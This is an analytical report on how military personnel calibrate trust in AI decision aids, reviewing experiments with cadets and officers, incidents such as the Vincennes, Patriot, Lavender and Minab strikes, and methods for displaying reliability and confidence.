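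The difference may also reflect skill at the task. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the civilians, who scored 52% in practice, could barely do it. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by accepting advice, even bad advice, while a cadet who is right 77% of the time has good reason to reject advice they disagree with. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and found that the scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a coarse measure of skill, so the adjustment may have missed much of the difference.

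The three-year gap between the surveys is a harder problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point seems right for participants' initial answers but is less convincing for their decisions to accept advice, because by 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while civilians agreed, by 26.6 points. Military education could have produced that difference, but so could three more years of using AI. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

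For these reasons the comparison can't isolate the effect of West Point's training, and Kahn and colleagues say they did not establish why the cadets did better. In their regression, AI background did not predict commission errors, so the result doesn't support the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. However, the regression tested for a steady rise or fall in errors as AI background increased, and would have missed most of a rise followed by a fall.

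### Did cadets reject good advice?

The 44.4% figure for cadets seems to show widespread algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They also conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to follow an algorithm when it is right.

The conclusion depends on how the researchers coded rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the first answer, but their table seems to include rounds in which it agreed as well. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an algorithm advised them in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, and the table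 has 1,592. Advice that is right at random half the time contradicts the first answer in about half of all rounds, however skilled the participant is, so a table of only contradictions should have had about 260 rounds for cadets and 780 for civilians.

So the table appears to include every easier round with advice from an algorithm. "Following" advice meant switching to it, which participants could not do if they already agreed with it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. This would explain the high rate of supposed aversion. The cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 rounds, so 229 cases of aversion would mean that they rejected it nearly nine times in ten, but in most of those cases they had probably been right from the start.

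If this reading of the numbers is correct, the experiment doesn't show how often either group rejected advice that would have helped them. Measuring that would require relative AI reliance, which leaves out rounds where the first answer was already right. The finding on wrong advice is less affected by this problem, because someone who already agreed with a wrong answer can't be counted as switching to it.

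Even with different coding, a refusal to switch would not prove distrust, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because the participant may have been confident in the first answer. They also point out that the experiment could not detect omission errors. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, and every round asked them about an aircraft already on the screen. The experiment therefore did not test whether cadets would stop searching for aircraft that the software hadn't marked.

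### Responding to claims about testing

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made little difference. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the well-tested adviser (11.7%) and the one still being tested (11.4%), although Horowitz and Kahn found more switching towards well-tested advisers in the full sample of 9,000 people.

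Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and in a real unit, relying more on software that had passed serious tests would be sensible. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy. Both advisers were right half the time, no better than chance, and participants received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any advice appeared. The cadets therefore adjusted their reliance to a claim about effectiveness. The same habit would protect them if the army described its software accurately, but inflated or outdated descriptions would mislead them.

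More senior officers also respond to stated performance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated their trust in nine hypothetical technologies on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. In this conjoint experiment, he randomly varied nine features of the technologies, including their purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian deaths they caused and the soldiers they saved, to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

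| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Precision raised trust and full autonomy lowered it, especially for strikes. One officer wanted any strike system without a human to hold accountable to be more than 95% accurate. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower for technologies that caused the most deaths than for those that caused at most two. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia also had it.

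The officers distinguished between technologies in sensible ways, which is evidence against the idea that the military trusts anything labelled AI. But ratings like these can't be compared directly with accuracy, and they probably mix trust with approval. Lushenko defines trust as a belief that technology will perform reliably as expected. A weapon could perform exactly as expected and still kill a thousand civilians, and an officer who gives it a low rating may be objecting to the deaths.

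It is also unclear how far the findings apply to software that advises commanders. The paper presents them as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, while Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, presents the same survey as evidence about fighting alongside machines on the battlefield. The survey's scenario described a technology and its results but didn't ask officers to consider a recommendation.

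The sample was small, with nearly a hundred usable responses that produced just over 800 ratings, and Lushenko does not claim that it represents the US military. In November 2023 he repeated the survey with nearly 500 Reserve Officers' Training Corps cadets at civilian universities. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate technology, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. This fits poorly with the wariness of the West Point cadets, though those cadets acted on advice, while the cadets in this survey only rated descriptions.

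### Why Israeli personnel preferred a human analyst

The largest experiments on military personnel are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. Shereshevsky and the political scientists Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler replicated the interface and functions of a real AI system for military targeting for two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the team's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence on a target from either an AI system or human analysts, and the researchers would see which source participants deferred to more.

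Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than an algorithm, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as strong evidence of algorithmic aversion. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

A preference for human analysts counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm's advice was good enough to follow, which an approval rate doesn't establish. Suppose a participant believes that 90% of the analysts' targets are genuine but only 80% of the system's. Preferring the analysts is good calibration if those beliefs are accurate and a mistake if the system is really as accurate as the analysts, but the approval rates are the same in both cases.

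Although the replica gave participants comparable intelligence from both sources, a difference in approval is not necessarily prejudice. The source of a report is evidence about whether the report is true, so it is reasonable to believe a reliable source more than an unreliable one when both report the same thing. Participants may also have cared about something other than accuracy, since a human analyst can answer questions and take responsibility for a mistake. The project page lists gaps in accountability among the reasons people might prefer human intelligence.

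The gap may be larger for strikes with heavy collateral damage because participants wanted to be more certain before approving them, even if they trusted the algorithm just as much. For example, a participant might want to be 70% sure before approving a strike that endangers few civilians, and 85% sure before approving one that endangers many. If the participant is always 90% sure that the analysts are right and 80% sure that the algorithm is, they will approve low-damage strikes from both sources but high-damage strikes only from the analysts.

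People can trust an algorithm less than they trust a human and still trust it too much. Suppose participants approved 85 of every 100 targets from analysts and 75 of every 100 from a system. If only 60 of the system's 100 targets were genuine, at least 15 of those 75 approvals would be wrong. *Black Box Warfare* found no automation bias, which means that participants did not defer to the machine more than to a person, but they may still have approved too many strikes from both.

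More detailed information reduced the preference for humans. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detail eliminated the gap. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the first experiment gave no such detail, while the second showed three pieces of source data for each strike. If that is right, the evidence for the effect of explanations comes from comparing two experiments, and differences between their participants could account for part of the effect.

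The simplest explanation is that participants who could see the evidence judged it directly and cared less about who had collected it. That would be an improvement if it helped them separate good recommendations from bad ones. But the gap between human and machine would also shrink if explanations made people approve more of the system's strikes, whether sound or unsound, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which explanations had roughly this effect. A smaller gap therefore does not by itself show better calibration. A test of calibration would have to include recommendations known to be wrong and check whether participants rejected more of them after seeing the explanation.

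### Labels that did not change the decision to shoot

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) tested 81 trainee officers on decisions that could be checked against a correct answer. The tests took place at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and were allowed to shoot, by clicking a mouse, only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one set of clips a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other a person walked past with a gun or a phone.

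A third of the clips had correct labels in the style of computer-vision software, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. The labels made no difference for the first 54 trainees, who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected the footage was too easy, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27.

| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
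| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The researchers report these figures as results for the clips with the cabin, but the figures average to the overall rates for both sets.) Labels had no statistically significant effect in any of the team's models, and the trainees did slightly better on blurred footage with wrong labels than with correct ones.

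The study was too small to show that labels have no effect. Each cell of the table rests on about 216 decisions for clear footage and 108 for blurred. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of correct over wrong labels is roughly −5 to +11 percentage points in clear footage and −15 to +9 in blurred footage. Both intervals include a benefit of eight points, which would matter a great deal to a unit that opens fire often.

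Trainees made enough mistakes that correct labels could have helped. The camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees shot the person holding it. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the team's model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision if the object was a rifle and 32% if it was a camera. In blurred footage, the figures are 87% and 20%. The model estimates a single effect of labels across all objects, so it does not show whether a correct label helped with the camera.

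Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless conclude that trainees hesitated to fire. They report that in clear footage, 96.1% of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire, and 68.9% when it was to shoot. These figures contradict the model, in which trainees nearly always shot at a rifle and often shot at a camera. The figures and the model agree if the percentages are instead the shares of decisions to hold fire (96.1%) and to shoot (68.9%) that were correct. On that reading, the trainees fired in about two-thirds of the clear clips, although only half of those clips called for it, and their main mistake was shooting people who posed no threat. Most felt that they had decided correctly even when they hadn't.

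Ignoring the labels was the trainees' best policy, and they had grounds for it, so it would be wrong to call this algorithm aversion. The labels were right half the time, while trainees without labels were right about 78% of the time in clear footage and 67% in blurred footage. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the trainees were told in their briefing that labels could be wrong. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake, which would usually have come within the first few clips because the labels were so inaccurate.

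That reaction could be a problem with better software. Someone who stops listening after one error will also abandon an aid that is right 95% of the time, though the experiment did not establish whether the trainees would have done so. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that the result may have arisen because people prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar system. The trainees' own reports give this some support. In clear footage, about half said correct labels had not affected them. When the footage was blurred, more said labels had influenced them, for better or worse, but their decisions did not reflect this.

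### Why the results differ

The four studies asked different questions, and the differences explain much of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Study | What participants judged | How often the advice was right | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Aircraft on a screen | Half the time | Changes to a first answer |
| Lushenko | Descriptions of technologies | No advice given | Stated trust |
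| *Black Box Warfare* | Proposed strikes | Not established | Approval of strikes, by source |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | People in short videos | Half the time | Decisions to shoot |

How easily participants could check the advice probably matters most. The West Point cadets and the Australian trainees could see the object themselves, so the algorithm's advice only supplemented what they saw. The Israeli participants were assessing intelligence that somebody else had gathered, so their results show whether they preferred to trust a machine or a person. Their situation is closer to that of a commander who approves targets from a headquarters.

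The stakes also differed. West Point cadets accepted advice from algorithms and humans about equally often, but they were identifying an aircraft, in a task that didn't mention deaths. The Israeli personnel were approving strikes with stated collateral damage. The officers in Lushenko's study gave their lowest ratings to technologies that killed many civilians. People may well not care whether technical advice comes from a human or an algorithm, but still want a human behind a decision to kill. No experiment has varied the source of advice and the stakes separately with the same participants, so this remains a guess.

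None of these results supports a single answer for the whole military. The experiments include cadets who resist bad advice about aircraft and officers who distrust autonomous weapons. The same army can also contain analysts who no longer look beyond the boxes on their screens, but no such analysts appear in the experiments.

### What the experiments leave out

The American and Australian teams scored only students' decisions. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, which is far too short to test the reliability paradox. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that real battlefield situations can last for hours and that tired people make worse decisions. Some of their trainees found the 20-second clips too slow, so they had ample time to rely on their own eyes.

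Rank and role may also affect trust. The evidence from senior officers consists of ratings, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments on non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers. A sergeant who has operated a detector every night for a year may know its weaknesses much better than a cadet does, or may have stopped noticing them.

The participants also had almost nothing at stake. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, whether their answers were right or wrong. Real consequences could make people more careful, or make them prefer to share the blame with a machine. Participants who know researchers are studying their use of AI may also scrutinise the AI more than they would on an ordinary shift.

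Another difference is the number of targets to review. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could produce fifty in a day. A person who questions the machine's evidence for one strike may have no time to do so for the fiftieth. Commanders can also set procedures that require staff to accept an algorithm's output. Kahn and colleagues note that if such a procedure requires more reliance on the algorithm than its accuracy warrants, bad decisions will follow even when no individual operator shows automation bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

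Threats were also unrealistically common. Half of the Australian clips contained a real threat, so participants expected to find one. Operators who watch a feed in which one object in fifty is hostile are more likely to miss a threat that the software doesn't flag. None of the four experiments asked people to search for targets that an algorithm had failed to flag.

The most important missing experiment would give military personnel an algorithm whose advice is worth following some of the time. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend a reliability of 80% in future work, which would at least make the advice worth considering. Researchers would learn more from an aid that was good on clear images and poor on cluttered ones, because they could see whether operators learned when to follow it and when to question it. Recording each operator's unaided answer first would also let them separate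 people who reject good advice from people who never needed it.

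## What has happened when trust and performance diverged in military operations?

Experimenters know whether the advice was right because they wrote it, but investigators of a real strike have to reconstruct what the software showed and what the crew believed. Five cases dominate the discussion of military decision support, and the evidence for them is uneven. Official inquiries reported on the two older cases, both involving air-defence systems. Most of what outsiders know about the other three comes from unnamed officers and officials who spoke to journalists.

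### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* a year earlier.

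In the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports most of this account. Data recorded on the ship showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, while sailors reported a descent and a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But "identified" is probably too strong, because Aegis supplied evidence that pointed to an airliner and the crew had to decide what the aircraft was.

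Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as harm caused by a bias against automation. The evidence for that is thin, because the sailors reported readings that Aegis had not given, rather than arguing that it was wrong. Fogarty's investigation pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. Trusting the display more would not correct a misread altitude. The captain was relying on what his sailors told him, so greater trust in Aegis would have helped him only if he had looked at the readings himself.

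### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the US Army's ground-based Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado that the system misclassified as a radar-homing missile, and both crew members died. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it, but nobody died.

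In at least some of these incidents, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. This is a commission error, and it happened even though a human was making the decision, as the procedure required. The operators were confident in Patriot because it had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War and because their training consisted largely of rote drills. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the army after the shootdowns, blamed both uncritical trust in the automation and training that left crews without the expertise to supervise it.

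The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It considered the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission.

The mismatch was partly a base-rate problem, because coalition aircraft over Iraq far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Suppose friendly aircraft make 10,000 flights past a battery's radar while the enemy fires ten missiles. A system that detects all ten missiles and misclassifies only one friendly flight in 2,000 will raise five false alarms, so a third of its missile warnings will be false. Crews trained in drills full of incoming missiles would expect almost none of the warnings to be false.

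### How the army and the navy supervised similar systems

Aegis and Patriot are useful to compare because they can do much the same things without human input. The table is based on one by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita.

| Division of work | Aegis (navy) | Patriot (army) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies each radar track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| System identifies tracks | Three functions that the crew can switch on separately | One automatic identification mode |
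| System picks out threats, crew fires | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic engagement |
| System fires unless somebody stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic engagement |

The army and navy used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. In the navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material also told sailors that parts of the system were prone to fail. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the army had organised itself to favour the system's decisions, while the navy had organised itself to favour people's.

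That conclusion seems right as a description of policy, but it is hard to tell from the accidents which policy was safer, because there are very few of them, they happened fifteen years apart, and they involved different threats. The navy manual that the study quotes dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it can't show how sailors thought in 1988. It may reflect what the navy learned from the disaster.

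The manual also shows that scepticism about a machine is different from caution about shooting. It warns sailors that the equipment for querying an aircraft's transponder may be faulty, and tells them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew could distrust its equipment exactly as much as it should, follow this rule, and still shoot down an airliner whose transponder was broken.

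### Lavender and the accepted error rate

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

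The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Some of this disagreement could be about words, since a database that combines evidence about people might also rank them. But the officers and the military also contradict each other about what reviewers did. Neither the rule nor one officer's report of taking 20 seconds establishes how reviewers generally examined targets.

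The officers' most important allegation for calibration is that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. If so, the people in charge had an estimate of the system's actual effectiveness and may have judged its accuracy correctly. They accepted that one name in ten would be wrong, or about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

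On this account, there may have been almost no gap between Lavender's perceived and actual effectiveness, although writers often cite it as an example of automation bias. The short review would then have followed from the policy, since checking only that a target is male cannot reveal that the system has wrongly marked a man as a militant. A gap may still have existed among lower ranks or developed later. The officers also said that the number of people marked changed with how broadly the army defined a militant, and a 90% figure measured under one definition may not hold under another.

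### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Officials told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. Legal scholars cited in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) said the US government had still not acknowledged the strike by late November.

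The Pentagon began investigating in March and has not published its findings. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the work had been nearly complete for months, and that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The account of the findings below therefore comes from people who described them to reporters.

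These people largely agree about the data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American target database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to that database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

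Reports about the satellite images do not fit together well. Planners reportedly used images about seven years old, from around 2019, that did not show the school. But The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, reports that commercial images showed dividing walls by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures in 2018. Either the planners' images were older or poorer than the reports suggest, or nobody recognised the signs of a school in them. Newer images would fix the first problem but might not help people recognise those signs.

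Officials also blamed haste and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise the target list. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand. American doctrine also includes target vetting, a separate, optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

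Re-examining every target would have been possible. If each of 1,000 targets had taken half an hour, about 60 analysts could have finished in one eight-hour shift. Half an hour is a guess, and some sites would have needed far longer, but a reviewer with recent commercial images might have noticed a football field and a playground fairly quickly.

The role of AI is the least settled part of the case. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report of hundreds of strike coordinates. Neither figure shows that the software proposed the school as a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the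 school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who held humans responsible.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a later Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users trust it to do something else.

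If the officials are right, staff who had seen Maven assemble data well assumed that it also checked the data, a failure of what Lee and See call specificity. Software that never looks for stale records gives no warning whether the target is valid or a school, so the lack of a warning is not evidence either way. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. That suggests that in February Maven either lacked such tools or had versions that would not have caught this error.

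### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to prepare an operation against the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, found that an analyst had written it with AI, and concluded that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

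The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had given the chatbot information about the ship's manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources told CNN the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and that two of them described armed personnel preparing to board it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack, but the more detailed accounts describe an interception and boarding. One source said the report "almost started a war," which is that person's judgement of what might have followed.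 CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so none of this is officially confirmed.

Two groups seem to have trusted the claim too much, for different reasons. The analyst apparently accepted a chatbot's reading of the cargo without checking it well enough. Cargoes of nuclear components are so rare that most alarms about them would be false, even from an accurate tool, so the claim needed extensive checking.

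The officers who received the report did not know that a chatbot was involved, so they had no opinion of it. The format was familiar, and they trusted the report as they had learned to trust those written by human analysts. Accurate beliefs about chatbots would not have helped them until someone told them where the claim came from. Officials also told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

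### Which failures could better calibrated operators have prevented?

Most of the cases have several causes, and some of the entries below depend on disputed or anonymous accounts.

| Case | Individual over-trust | Individual under-trust | Bad data | Organisational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | No | Doubtful: the crew misreported the readings | No | Unclear |
| Patriot | Yes | No | Yes: false classifications | Automatic default, rote training |
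| Lavender | Alleged | No | About one name in ten, reportedly | Reported acceptance of that error rate |
| Minab | Reported for some staff | No | Yes: outdated database entry | Haste, staff cuts, optional vetting |
| Chinese ship | Probable for the analyst | No | Yes: false claim about cargo | No common standard for checking AI output |

None of the five cases is a clear example of someone rejecting good advice from a machine. Such rejections may still be common, because a wrongly dismissed alert seldom leads to an inquiry. Cases that become famous because somebody died, or nearly did, tend to overstate the share of errors that involve over-trust, and they can't show how often either over-trust or under-trust occurs.

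Better calibrated trust would have helped most clearly in the case of the Chinese ship. An analyst who knew how often chatbots misread such material would have checked the manifest before writing anything, and spending hours on the check would have done no harm. The officials who looked closely found the mistake in time.

Knowing that Maven did not check for stale intelligence might also have prevented the Minab strike, because staff would have had a reason to check for it themselves. They would have needed time, recent images and the authority to delay a strike, and it is uncertain whether they had these. Correcting the database entry in 2019 would have been more reliable, because it would not have depended on what anyone believed about Maven.

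The Patriot crews had much less room to act on more accurate beliefs about their system. An operator who knew that many missile warnings were false would still have had to decide, within a minute or so, whether a particular one was, and waiting could have killed everyone at the battery. Calibration would have helped if the army, whose job it was, had also given the crew a quick second source of information, such as a link to a headquarters that could see where friendly aircraft were flying.

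On the *Vincennes*, more accurate trust in Aegis would probably have changed little, because the crew believed they were reporting what it showed. If the officers' account of Lavender is true, better calibrated reviewers would have known that about one name in ten was wrong, but not which ones. They could have refused to approve strikes for that reason or asked for longer reviews, but only their commanders could have changed the error rate the army was willing to accept.

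## Can the display tell operators when to trust a recommendation?

A yellow box looks the same whether the algorithm is right or wrong, so analysts need other information to know which boxes to doubt. The display could also show the system's overall reliability, its confidence in each recommendation, a warning that conditions differ from those in testing, the age and source of the data, or an explanation. Any of these can be wrong, and people don't always use them well even when they are accurate.

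### An overall reliability figure

The simplest option is to tell operators how often the system is right. Canadian researchers tried this with combat identification aids, which help soldiers distinguish friends from enemies. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, simulated a rifle-mounted aid that queries a transponder worn by friendly soldiers. The aid identifies a target as a friend if it receives a reply and as "unknown" if it doesn't, because the target could be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

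Twenty-four people did the task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was. The researchers measured reliance through response bias, a person's general willingness to shoot, rather than their ability to tell friend from enemy. Those who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more appropriately. Across participants, though, beliefs about reliability did not correlate with reliance, while trust correlated with both. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small, but it fits the idea that someone can know how reliable an aid is and still not act on it.

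Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, compared ways of displaying an aid's reliability, such as a pie chart or a mesh, either combined with the aid's identification or separate from it. The format affected how appropriately people relied on the aid.

A correct figure can also become wrong when the base rate changes. If one transponder in ten has failed, a person marked "unknown" is an enemy 91% of the time when friends and enemies are equally common, but only 53% of the time when nine in ten of the people a soldier meets are friends.

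*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a study of aids for finding and identifying targets, found that the reliability an aid needs to improve performance varies with the task and with the outcome being measured. These factors affected trust less than they affected performance, which suggests that observers may not notice how an aid is changing their results.

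A more basic limitation of an average is that operators who know only a system's overall reliability struggle to decide, case by case, whether to follow it, as McGuirl and Sarter (2006) argue in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. The operator in the earlier example knew only that the aid was right 82.5% of the time, and so followed it into the clutter. People may also discount the average they are given. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which people often gave more weight to the accuracy they observed than to the accuracy they had been told. An operator who has seen forty correct boxes in a row may give that experience more weight than an official figure of 90%.

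### Stated confidence must itself be right

A system can instead attach a probability to each recommendation. This helps only if the probabilities are correct, so testers have to check them first. They sort recommendations into groups with similar stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of recommendations that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

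$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_k - \text{accuracy}_k\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of recommendations in group $k$ and $N$ is the total. A hypothetical test of 1,000 recommendations might give these results.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
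| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |

The calibration error is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 5.5$ percentage points. This system is overconfident. An analyst who relied on its stated 80% confidence would expect 20% of those recommendations to be wrong, but 30% would be.

Stated confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. The earlier aid, right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 70% in clutter, could report 82.5% for every image and have a calibration error of zero, provided that the two conditions stayed equally common. It would also have an error of zero if it reported 95% for clear images and 70% for cluttered ones. Only the second display would let the operator reach 87.5% accuracy by ignoring the aid in clutter. Testers therefore need to know how much the stated confidence varies, and should calculate the error separately for each condition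 so that overconfidence in clutter and underconfidence elsewhere don't cancel out.

### Why confidence fails in new conditions

Confidence that was right in testing can be badly wrong in the field, partly because of how many image classifiers produce it. The network calculates a score for each category, and the software converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. With the two categories "launcher" and "lorry", the confidence that an object is a launcher is

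$$p = \frac{e^{s_1/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + e^{s_2/T}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores for launcher and lorry. Developers can choose $T$ after training to make confidence match accuracy on a set of test images, a method called temperature scaling. If the scores are 4 and 1 and $T$ is 1, the confidence is 95%. If such objects turn out to be launchers only 82% of the time, setting $T$ to 2 brings the confidence down to 82%.

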